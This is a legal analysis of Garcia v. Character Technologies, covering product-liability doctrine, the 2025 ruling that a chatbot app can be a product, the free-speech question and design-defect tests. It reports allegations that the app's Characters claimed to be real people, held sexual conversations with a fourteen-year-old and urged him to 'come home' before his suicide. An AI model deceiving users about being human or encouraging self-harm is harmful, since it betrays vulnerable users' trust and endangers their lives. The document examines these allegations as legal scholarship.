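# AI chatbots as products: design-defect liability after Garcia v. Character Technologies

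## The case and the law it relies on

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a lawsuit over the death of a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida who had spent ten months talking to chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the chatbot app, its two founders and Google. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida declined to dismiss the suit. Her order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), let Garcia proceed with claims under product liability law, which makes manufacturers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products.

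American courts have applied that law to products such as trucks and power tools for some sixty years, but have mostly declined to apply it to software. The usual reasons, according to the law firm Reed Smith in *Courts redefining software as product generates new risks*, are that software is intangible, that customers often license it rather than buy it, and that its failures look more like bad service or broken contracts than faulty manufacture. Conway's order departed from that practice, in a case about a kind of software few courts had considered. Bloomberg Law, in *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), called the suit a "novel case" on what counts as a design defect in consumer AI. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represent the boy's parents, describes it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* as the first wrongful-death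 suit against an AI chatbot company.

Character Technologies said that it would keep fighting the case and that its app had safety features for minors, and Google said that it strongly disagreed with the decision, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

### The facts as Garcia alleged them

The account below is mostly Garcia's, from the amended complaint she filed in November 2024. Conway had to assume it was true, and no court has since found that it was.

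As engineers at Google, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed LaMDA, a large language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own) for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, because humans are used to finding a speaker's intention behind fluent words. The two engineers left in November 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which released its app, Character A.I., on the web almost a year later. In 2023 the company raised $193 million and began to run its model on Google's cloud. On 2 August 2024 it announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google took a non-exclusive licence to the model and hired back both founders, along with several key employees.

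Users of the app exchange messages with "Characters", which imitate celebrities, fictional people or types such as a teacher or an interviewer. The basic version is free and a premium version costs $9.99 a month. Users can also create Characters by supplying a name and a description, although Garcia alleged that the company's programming and training data still largely determine how these Characters behave. Much of her complaint concerns how human the Characters seem. Three dots appear while a Character is supposedly typing, and the replies contain stutters and noises such as "Uhm". Many Characters told users who asked that they were real people. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages twelve and over.

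Sewell Setzer III began using Character A.I. on 14 April 2023, shortly after turning fourteen, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. He talked mostly to Characters modelled on figures from the television series *Game of Thrones*, and some of the exchanges were romantic or sexual. Garcia alleged that he was addicted within a couple of months. He left his school basketball team, spent more time alone in his room and did worse in class. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about the app and attributed his problems to social media. On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and wrote to his favourite Character that he would come home to her, and the app replied with a message asking him to do so. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

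Conway's order gives 2025 as the year Garcia's son died, but this is a misprint. Garcia filed suit in October 2024, and *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, in the ABA Journal, dates the death to February 2024. Garcia, a lawyer, told the journal that she learned of her son's attachment to the chatbot only after he died.

Her complaint combines what lawyers would call content claims and design claims. The content claims are that the ideas or words the app delivered caused harm, and they cover the Characters' sexual talk and remarks about suicide. The design claims are that the way the app was made caused harm. She alleges that the company did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report a problem or block indecent material, and gave the Characters human mannerisms. Much of the litigation depends on whether the two kinds of claim can be separated.

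### Product liability

If a bottle of soda explodes while you are putting it in the fridge, you can seek compensation from its maker (Johnson, 2025, *From Dolls to Downloads*). For a long time, such claims were hard to win. Under contract law, as the legal scholar Pushaw recounts, only someone who had bought the goods directly from the seller could recover for a breach of the seller's implied promise that they were sound. The alternative was to sue for negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care, but then the injured person had to show what the manufacturer had done carelessly inside a factory that he or she had never seen.

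In a 1940s case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, California judge Roger Traynor argued that injured consumers should not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, because mass production had left them without the means or skill to check whether a product was sound. Two decades later, he made this argument law in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a case about a man injured by a home workshop machine. The new rule was strict liability, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* quotes Traynor's explanation that the rule was meant to make manufacturers bear the costs of such injuries, rather than "the injured persons who are powerless to protect themselves".

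The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, then put the rule in the form that most states took up. The Institute publishes summaries of judge-made law called Restatements, which bind nobody until a court adopts them, though courts often do. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from the mid-1960s, makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". Under the full text, which CALI reprints in *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, the seller is liable even if it took "all possible care" and even if the injured person never bought anything from it. In a 1976 opinion hosted by Justia, the Supreme Court of Alabama said this removed both the need for a contract and the need to prove a lack of care.

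Everything then depends on the word "defective". The Institute's later Restatement (Third), of 1998, sorts defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a fault in one unit, which came out differently from what its maker intended.
- A design defect is a flaw in how the maker planned every unit.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable risk. The claim built on it goes by the name "failure to warn".

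A Texas case in the CALI textbook shows why courts distinguish manufacturing defects from design defects. Tiburicio Ledesma lost control of a nearly new Ford pickup and hit two parked cars. He said the rear axle had come loose and caused the crash, but Ford said the crash had knocked the axle loose. A jury awarded Ledesma $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had asked the jury only whether the truck was unreasonably dangerous, without also asking whether it departed from Ford's own specifications. Without that second question, the jurors might have held Ford liable for the truck's design, and in Texas a design claim requires proof that a safer alternative design existed.

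Garcia's case is about design and warnings. Her complaint was that Character A.I. worked as its makers meant it to, not that her son had a faulty copy. Such claims are more contested than claims about manufacturing defects. Under the Third Restatement, a product is defective in design only if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and asking whether the maker should have chosen a different design is very close to asking whether the maker was careless. Turner and Richardson (1999) write in *Software Defect Classes and No-fault Liability* that the standard for manufacturing defects is strict, while the standard for design defects is based in negligence. Pushaw argues that the drafters of § 402A had only manufacturing defects in mind and that courts later stretched the section to cover design and warnings. If that is right, "strict" liability for a chatbot's design would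 stretch the section further. But courts have accepted the original extension for decades, and Pushaw's argument does little to change that now.

The other difficulty for Garcia is the word "product", which Section 402A does not define. Its commentary gives examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair, and all the ones Conway cited are physical objects. Section 19 of the Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed ...", which Bexis (2023), a blogger on drug and medical-device law, reads as limiting products to physical things. Section 19 excludes services, and its commentary approves of courts that refuse strict liability when the complaint is about information rather than the object carrying it. Under these rules, a reader could sue a publisher over an injury from a badly made binding, but generally not over harm from following the book's advice.

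The definition's second sentence adds that other things, such as electricity and land, count as products when people distribute and use them in a way "sufficiently analogous" to tangible goods. Electricity is intangible too, so being intangible cannot by itself rule something out, and lawyers have used this sentence to argue that software is a product. Turner and Richardson reported in 1999 that commentators already agreed that many software systems were products. No court had yet applied strict liability to one, but they wrote that "the day is certainly coming."

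Florida's courts follow § 402A, and Conway quoted § 19 only in a footnote. Because § 402A does not define "product," the Florida Supreme Court considers the purpose of strict liability and decisions in other states before it extends the rule to a new situation. A Florida judge faced with an unfamiliar product is therefore supposed to consult Traynor's reasoning about powerless consumers.

### Why the label matters

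A strict-liability claim in Florida requires a defective "product", so if Character A.I. is a service, the plaintiff is left mainly with negligence. According to *Built to blame*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, a plaintiff suing over an AI service would have to show that the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care and fell short of it, and that damage followed. Courts often take the standard of care from a profession such as medicine or law, but it is hard to say which profession would supply one for a chatbot that plays a character from a fantasy series. If the app is a product, the plaintiff can argue about the app itself and its risks, with less need to show who at the company was careless and when.

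Calling a chatbot a product also expands who can be sued, because product liability can extend to a firm that supplied a part of someone else's finished product. Garcia used that rule against Google.

Garcia's suit would have survived in some form even if Conway had called the app a service, because Garcia also pleaded negligence, which does not require a product, and Conway let that claim proceed too. Even when an app is classified as a product, a plaintiff must still prove that the defect caused the death.

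### What a motion to dismiss tests

Conway ruled on motions to dismiss, in which defendants ask the court to end a suit before the two sides have exchanged evidence. The judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, draws every reasonable inference in the plaintiff's favour, and decides whether the defendant would then be liable under the law. The claim must be "plausible on its face", in the Supreme Court's phrase, and bare legal conclusions do not count. The defendants cannot win at this stage by presenting evidence that the allegations are false.

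Most of Garcia's claims passed.

| Claim | Basis | Outcome, 21 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, design defect | The app's design was unsafe | Proceeds, so far as it concerns the app's design and not the ideas expressed in it |
| Failure to warn | Garcia would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers | Proceeds |
| Negligence | The defendants released an app whose risks they could foresee and control | Proceeds |
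| Negligence per se (carelessness shown by breach of a statute) | Sexual exchanges with a minor, contrary to a Florida child-protection law | Proceeds |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Characters presented as real people | Proceeds |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendants kept subscription fees and the boy's personal data | Proceeds |
| Wrongful death | The defendants' wrongs caused the death | Proceeds among the "remaining claims", with no separate analysis |
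| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct | Dismissed, with no leave to amend |

The emotional-distress claim failed for reasons that help explain why Garcia's lawyers wanted to use product law. Florida courts typically look for offensive physical contact before they call conduct outrageous, and everything here happened through a screen. The conduct must also target the person suing, or a close relative in that person's presence, and Garcia didn't know about the chats at the time. An emotional-distress claim treats the app's messages roughly as the acts of a person who wrongs another. A design-defect claim doesn't require physical contact or the parent's presence.

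Some claims survived with little support. Conway let the negligence per se claim proceed even though she observed that both sides had offered only "conclusory statements" on whether the chats amounted to simulated sexual activity under the statute. She also let the unjust enrichment claim proceed, while acknowledging that the exchange of evidence might show Garcia's allegation about Google's access to her son's data to be untrue. This is normal at this stage, when judges are supposed to be generous to plaintiffs. For the same reason, the order is not evidence that Character A.I. was defective, that a different design would have been safer, or that the app caused Sewell Setzer's death.

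Lawyers on both sides have read Judge Conway's ruling in ways that favour their own position. Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared" to hold that chatbot output is speech at this stage, but Tech Justice Law reports that she "correctly concluded" that it lacks the human intent needed to count as speech under the First Amendment. She did hold that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's design claims, but a defence-minded Mondaq article, *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims*, treats that question as still open. The article is right that the record before her consisted of allegations.

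Most of the evidence that might have settled the facts stayed out of public view. In September 2025 Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee, in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, that her lawyers had reviewed her son's last messages but that she had not been allowed to read them, because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets. FIRE, a free-speech group critical of the order, notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at once when a judge denies a motion to dismiss, so a higher court did not automatically review this ruling. The ruling does not bind other courts, because it came from a single trial court. JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case before any jury had heard it.

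## How the court treated the app as a product

The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment barred every claim and that Character A.I. was a service, which would have ended the product claims. In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Judge Conway answered the service argument with a limited holding that the app was a product. She rejected the First Amendment argument only for the time being.

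### Precedents on words and on apps

Garcia's lawyers called the service argument "all or nothing". They accepted that the app had some aspects of a service but argued that it also had many aspects of a product. Conway had no definition of a product to apply under Florida law, so she turned to other courts' decisions on things that resemble a chatbot. Florida's Supreme Court had also looked to other courts before extending strict liability to injured bystanders and to companies that lease products.

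One line of cases favoured the company, since courts generally refuse to treat ideas, information or words as products. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* is a well-known example, though Conway did not cite it. Tyler Tone's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (2026) recounts how two foragers in 1988 cooked mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* wrongly identified as safe. Both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, and a federal appeals court ruled against them.

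Conway's own examples involved games and stories. In *Wilson v. Midway Games*, a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its ideas. In *Watters v. TSR*, a case about *Dungeons & Dragons*, the court declined to extend strict liability "to words or pictures". The plaintiffs in *James v. Meow Media* blamed video games, films and internet material for a killer's actions. The appeals court distinguished the "tangible containers" of ideas, which can be products, from the ideas themselves.

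These cases alone would have defeated much of Garcia's suit, since her son died after exchanging messages with a chatbot. But other judges had treated apps as products when the fault lay in the app. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial judge held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from ideas or expressions in it. *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), from Conway's district, reached a similar result for a dating app. The plaintiff challenged Grindr's decisions to omit age detection and show the nearest users first, and did not try to hold Grindr liable for users' messages.

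Neither case is strong authority. *Brookes* came from a trial court, and *Grindr* was only a recommendation to a district judge, who never adopted it because the parties ended the case first. Character Technologies' model also generated the messages that Garcia complained about, whereas Grindr's users wrote their own messages and the content of Lyft's screen did not matter to the crash. The two cases support the idea that an app can be a product, but they offer little help when an app's alleged danger lies partly in the text it produces.

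Courts have also split over whether to treat social media platforms as products. A California state judge called Facebook "more akin to a service than a product" in 2023, while a federal judge in the same state examined the platforms' features one by one and compared the alleged defects to those of physical goods.

Conway held that Character A.I. is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within the app. This closely follows the wording of *Brookes*.

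### Sorting the allegations

Conway classified four of Garcia's complaints as about design and two as about content. The third column of the table below adds a test she did not apply.

| Allegation | Conway's sorting | Could the company fix it without changing the Characters' words? |
|---|---|---|
| No check of users' ages | Design | Yes |
| No tool for reporting problems | Design | Yes |
| No way for users to exclude indecent content | Design | No, because a filter works by removing words |
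| Human mannerisms | Design | Mostly no, because most of them are in the text |
| Sexual conversations | Content | No |
| Remarks about suicide | Content | No |

The mannerisms are the hardest to classify. As her example, Conway cited the paragraph of the complaint that describes stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm", which are part of what the Characters write. But the three dots that appear while a Character is "typing" belong to the interface, and the company could remove them without changing any reply.

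Conway's statement that the Characters "are programmed to employ human mannerisms" does not quite describe how a language model works. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, on how generative models differ from video-game characters. A video-game character speaks a line because a person programmed it in, whereas developers cannot say precisely why a generative model chooses one word over another. A Character could say "Uhm" without anyone at Character Technologies having written it.

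The company could still have made such mannerisms more or less likely. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that people set a model's objective, select its training data and decide who will use it, so its output combines many human intentions. That supports treating the mannerisms as design. FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), relies on much the same facts to conclude that the output is the developer's expression. It quotes the allegation in Garcia's complaint that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" all the Characters.

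Garcia thus needed to show that people controlled how the Characters behaved, while her lawyers denied that any human intended the Characters' sentences. These positions are compatible because a company can choose to make its Characters sound human without choosing any of the words they write. Hilbert describes a proposed test, "speech certainty", under which words are speech only if the speaker knows what the words are when saying them. Under that test, Character Technologies could have designed the mannerisms without itself saying "Uhm" to anyone. Conway did not adopt this or any other test for distinguishing design from expression.

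### The step from chats to design

Conway connected the two groups of allegations by writing that the boy's interactions with Characters may ultimately have harmed him, but "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She did not explain this further.

Taken literally, the statement that the harm was "only possible" because of the alleged defects is hard to reconcile with the facts Garcia alleged. Her son was above the app's minimum age rating, so an age check would have let him in unless the company also gave teenagers a more restricted version. A reporting tool helps only users who want to report something, and he had written in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with a Character. Human mannerisms such as stuttering may well have deepened his attachment, but a Character without them could have sent the same messages. Conway had to draw reasonable inferences in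 Garcia's favour, and she could reasonably infer that the alleged defects made the harm more likely, but that is a much weaker claim than "only possible".

The reasoning also has no obvious limit. Everything a chatbot writes depends on how its makers built it, so a plaintiff who cannot sue over a message about suicide could sue over the lack of a filter that would have blocked it. If that were enough, the words "so far as" in the holding would exclude almost nothing. Garcia told the Senate that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he should talk to someone who could help. That omission could be treated as a defect in the app's design, because a safety feature was missing, or as a complaint about the content of the chatbot's messages.

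In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, internet law scholar Eric Goldman calls the line between the app's defects and its ideas "illusory", because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He also faults Conway for not engaging with *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, a federal ruling from Illinois a month earlier. The plaintiffs in that case said that game companies could have fixed addictive features without changing any content. The judge compared this to saying that authors could be forbidden to end chapters on cliffhangers because moving a chapter heading doesn't change the book's content. If *Angelilli* is right, even the test in the table's third column is too generous to plaintiffs, because the arrangement of content can be expression.

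A ruling about Instagram suggests a stricter version of Conway's step. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl considered Section 230, the 1996 US statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. She noted that courts have rejected a "but-for" test, which would protect a platform whenever the harm would not have happened without such content. Conway's "only possible because of" is also a but-for test, but applied in the plaintiff's favour. Kuhl instead asked whether there was evidence that Instagram's features were a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under that standard, a chatbot plaintiff could not rely only on the fact that the app made the conversation possible. The standard would still not settle how to treat "Uhm", because the word is itself the design feature.

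A narrow reading of the holding is easier to defend. Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, takes up the ruling in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, posted on the Volokh Conspiracy legal blog the next day. She says that Conway's product analysis "seems correct" and that Conway avoided the usual free-speech defences by limiting the claims. Bambauer's summary of the design claims mentions age checks and control over indecent content but leaves out human mannerisms, the item most likely to bring those defences back. Under this reading, Garcia would keep her most straightforward design claims but might lose much of her complaint about how human the Characters seemed.

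Goldman argues that intangible things are never products, but the Third Restatement says electricity can be one. He also argues that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require one "until we hear otherwise". In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material. That decision did not concern chatbots, but it means that the First Amendment allows some age-check requirements.

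### The free-speech ruling

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and it can also prevent a court from awarding damages over someone's words. In *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, Clay Calvert (2025) describes how Character Technologies relied on this principle in its motion, citing many cases in which courts had dismissed negligence and product claims over allegedly harmful media, including media that plaintiffs blamed for a minor's suicide. The company also invoked its users' right to receive speech. Calvert points out that this second argument let the judge avoid deciding whether the speaker was the chatbot or its creators. Goldman sees a further advantage for the company, which did not have to call itself a publisher and so kept a possible defence to defamation suits.

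Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. Litigants can usually assert only their own, but the Supreme Court has made exceptions for sellers and others in similar positions. It allowed a beer vendor to challenge an Oklahoma law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women, and a lecturer who had given a contraceptive to an unmarried student to invoke the rights of unmarried people. Conway treated the company the same way because Garcia's suit sought to restrict its distribution of the app.

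A right to receive speech helps the company only if its users are receiving speech. The company compared Characters with the computer-controlled characters in video games, which the Supreme Court had protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Conway wanted to know how the two were alike. The Court had protected games because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot, but the company, she wrote, had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM is a large language model.)

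Conway took guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's selection of posts as a form of expression. Barrett wrote that if people decide to exclude a particular message and write an algorithm to find it, the algorithm carries out their choice. She left open whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model works out what is hateful. Conway thought Character A.I.'s output was closer to the second example "at this stage of the litigation", and said she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech.

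Many accounts, including TechSpot's *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected*, turned this into a ruling that chatbots have no free-speech protection. The full headline of AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* adds "that AI chatbots have free speech rights", but the defendants had not argued this. Conway did remark in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" protected by the Bill of Rights, and both Goldman and FIRE object that nobody had said it was.

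The parties and their allies overstated the ruling too. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), from Garcia's lawyers, announced that "The First Amendment does not apply here". NetChoice's *Amicus Brief Asking U.S. District Court in Garcia v. CharacterAI*, from a technology trade group that wanted a higher court to step in, also described the order as a ruling that AI output is unprotected. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, more accurately says that the court "punted". *The Listener's First Amendment* likewise ties the court's refusal to the stage of the case. The company could not end the suit early on this ground, but it could have raised the same defence again once there was evidence.

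### Critics of the speech ruling, and the plaintiff's replies

Conway's critics think the chatbot's output is clearly speech, a question she left open. Goldman says stringing words together is "literally the definition" of speech. FIRE compares chatting with the *Game of Thrones* Character to talking with an actor dressed as one, which the First Amendment would protect. Bambauer notes that Conway referred to "ideas or expressions within the app" a few pages after declining to call the output speech.

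Before the ruling, Garcia's lawyers had replied to this view by arguing that a chatbot produces predictive text, which is not speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). FIRE finds this hard to reconcile with defamation law, under which people have sued over false statements by chatbots. If the output is not speech, it cannot defame anyone. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided two days before Conway's order was filed, a Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation rules to text from ChatGPT and ruled for OpenAI.

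The critics make a stronger case about Barrett's opinion. FIRE points out that Barrett wrote only for herself and raised questions without resolving them. Calvert goes further in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He says Barrett was discussing how platforms sort posts written by other people, while Character A.I. generates new words. She was also concerned with a platform's right to make editorial choices, whereas Conway had just allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The digital-rights group EFF argues that this right covers even speech that the speaker has no right to make. If so, it matters much less whether a human chose each sentence. Conway could answer that there must still be speech for users to receive, but she did not explain why speech requires a human choice.

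Several critics also warn that the ruling could lead to censorship. FIRE says that if AI output is not speech, the government could forbid chatbots to criticise officials. Bambauer gives the example of a Florida law that bars ChatGPT from criticising the state's governor. Academic opinion gives these warnings some weight. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, fears that protecting AI output could have "dire" consequences, but he lists several prominent colleagues who think existing doctrine would often protect it as the speech of the developer or user.

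Garcia's lawyers also argued that even if the output is speech, the First Amendment does not protect harmful output of this kind. A court could accept this argument and still protect a chatbot's political commentary. Garcia told the Senate that an adult who had sent her son the same sexual messages would be in prison. The argument is stronger for those messages than for the final exchange, in which the chatbot asked him to "come home". The company maintained that none of the output fell into an unprotected category such as incitement or obscenity, and Conway did not decide the point.

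### The refused appeal

A federal judge may permit an immediate appeal if an order depends on a debatable question of law whose answer could end the case sooner. Character Technologies asked Judge Conway to allow one. FIRE supported the request, saying that whether a language model's output is speech is a purely legal question and that a ruling that it is might end the whole suit. It also warned that early rulings on new technology tend to last, citing *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an appeals court's broad reading of Section 230 that hundreds of other courts followed.

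Conway refused four motions to file amicus briefs (submissions from non-parties) on the request to certify an appeal, calling such briefs unhelpful, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). The family opposed the appeal, saying that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential" but that answering them would do little to move the case along, according to the summary in Mealey's *Family* (2025).

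On 15 July 2025 Conway denied the request for an immediate appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports two reasons. The case would go forward even if the appeals court reversed her, and that court would have to examine the plaintiffs' factual allegations, so the question was less purely legal than FIRE had suggested. The first reason fits her product holding, since a claim about a missing age check can survive even if the conversations are protected speech. FIRE's prediction that a ruling in favor of speech protection might end the suit makes sense only if the design claims are really about what the chatbot said.

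## What a plaintiff must still prove

If Garcia's case had gone to trial, the ruling that Character A.I. was a product would have settled only one element of her strict-liability claims. She would still have had to prove that the app had a defective design or lacked a necessary warning, and that the defect or missing warning caused her son's death.

### Two tests for a defective design

A product is defective under the consumer-expectations test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits, which courts usually judge by comparing the design with a safer alternative. States disagree about which test to use and what each side must prove.

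Florida law governed Garcia's suit. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), an asbestos case, the Florida Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectations test. It rejected the Third Restatement's requirement that plaintiffs prove a reasonable alternative design existed, partly because manufacturers shape consumers' expectations through marketing. Plaintiffs may still offer evidence of a safer design, and Florida's standard jury instructions also include the risk-utility test.

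California law favors plaintiffs even more. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court let plaintiffs win under either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-utility test. Under the risk-utility test, a plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court put that burden on manufacturers because they have most of the technical knowledge. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), it limited the consumer-expectations test to cases in which jurors can judge a product's safety from everyday experience.

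| State | Test for a design defect | Who has the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Consumer expectations, with risk-utility also in the jury instructions | Plaintiff |
| California | Either test | Plaintiff on expectations; manufacturer on risk and benefit, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury |
| Texas | Risk-utility, with a safer alternative design | Plaintiff |
| Iowa | The Third Restatement's reasonable alternative design | Plaintiff |

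Conway's order applied neither the consumer-expectations test nor the risk-utility test. The consumer-expectations test in *Aubin* would have helped Garcia at trial, because she could have argued that the app's rating for ages twelve and over shaped what parents expected. A California judge might decide under *Soule* that jurors have no everyday basis for judging a language model. The plaintiff would then have to rely on the risk-utility test, but the company would bear the burden of justifying the design.

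### One app under both tests

Suppose a chatbot app for teenagers has no age check and no feature that stops the conversation when a user writes about suicide and connects the user to a trained person. A sixteen-year-old confides in the chatbot for weeks and then harms himself.

Under the consumer-expectations test, jurors would consider what an ordinary user or parent would expect, given how the company advertised the app and what similar apps do. Many parents would expect an app for teenagers to react when a child writes about suicide, so the missing hand-off looks like a defect. The missing age check is a weaker ground, because parents know many apps accept whatever birth date a child types.

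The risk-utility test compares costs and benefits. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the app contributes to eight serious injuries a year, each counted as a $10 million loss. "Lost usefulness" covers false alarms that interrupt harmless stories and adults who leave rather than show identification.

| Added feature | Yearly cost | Lost usefulness | Injuries avoided | Value of injuries avoided | Net result |
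|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hand-off | $2 million | $2 million | 2.5 | $25 million | $21 million gain |
| Age check | $4 million | $7 million | 0.5 | $5 million | $6 million loss |
| Both | $6 million | $9 million | 3 | $30 million | $15 million gain |

The app is defective for lacking a safety feature if preventing the injuries is worth more than the feature's cost and the lost usefulness combined. On these numbers, the app is defective for lacking a hand-off but not for lacking an age check. A plaintiff who presents the two features as a package can hide the weakness of the age check, so the company would want jurors to consider each feature separately. If false alarms were so common that the usefulness lost to the hand-off rose to $24 million, the app would not be defective for lacking the hand-off either.

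The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows how well a feature works. The hand-off's total cost is $4 million, so it is worth adding if it avoids more than 0.4 injuries a year. If jurors can't tell from the evidence whether it would avoid 0.2 injuries a year or 2, the plaintiff loses in Texas, where the plaintiff has the burden of proof, and the company loses in California, where the burden is on the company.

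### When the alleged defect is in the model

A hand-off is a separate component that engineers can add, remove and test. A defect in the language model itself is harder to prove, because the model's behaviour comes from training and the same message can get different replies. The safer alternative would be a model trained differently, but retraining may also change its answers to other users, which makes the lost usefulness difficult to estimate.

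Experts could send one message to both models a thousand times and count the dangerous replies, which would give a fair comparison of risk for that message. But they could not replay a months-long relationship, because the user might have written something different after the first different reply.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) describes a similar problem with self-driving vehicles. If a truck accelerates into a traffic jam because its neural network mistook stopped cars for scenery, there may be no particular programming decision to blame. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that an AI system's independence obscures what its makers intended and could foresee. Their main example is a system that creates other AI agents to carry out a task. A companion chatbot is an easier case because the exchange is in writing and the company can usually produce a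 record of it.

It is also unclear which kind of defect a bad reply would be. If a company trains its model to refer suicidal users to help and the model instead encourages one to attempt suicide, the reply departs from what the company intended, as a badly made axle departs from its design. This resembles a manufacturing defect, for which liability is truly strict. But every user talks to the same model, so there is no single faulty unit. Mark Geistfeld, writing in The ALI Adviser, says the Third Restatement's drafters assumed that malfunctions are departures from the maker's evident intent. That assumption works for an airbag, which the maker intends to inflate under specific physical conditions, but he argues that it does not anticipate how AI software fails. He also says the drafters' approach discarded the consumer-expectations test as a relic. Florida kept that test, so a plaintiff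 there could argue that the chatbot's reply was less safe than users expect, without having to explain what went wrong inside the model.

In an abstract reproduced on LexBlog, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey call the difficulties of this "black-box" problem only "seemingly insurmountable". They may be right about chatbots, since a plaintiff can often avoid the problem by arguing that the features around the model are defective.

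### Duty and warning

In response to the negligence claim, the defendants argued that they had no duty to prevent Sewell Setzer's suicide because they had no special relationship with him. Florida law generally imposes such a duty only on someone who has taken custody and control of the person, such as a hospital that confines a patient. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son and relied instead on its control over an app that she said targeted minors. Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted in her order, however, that Garcia cited no authority for this theory.

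Conway instead based the duty on *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), in which a man was hurt when his trenching machine struck an underground electric cable. The Florida Supreme Court held that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" has a duty to lessen the risk or take precautions. The defendant must also be able to control that risk. Conway found both conditions met and called the complaint "replete" with allegations that the defendants knew of the app's dangers.

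This reasoning could cover almost any chatbot whose makers know it can harm people. But under *McCain*, duty depends only on general risks, and whether the particular injury was foreseeable is a question of causation. The plaintiff therefore still had to prove that the company was careless and that it could have foreseen this boy's death.

The failure-to-warn claim depends on Garcia's allegation that a warning would have led her to keep her son off the app. The defendants said she should have alleged that she monitored her son's use of technology or routinely read software warnings. Conway knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings.

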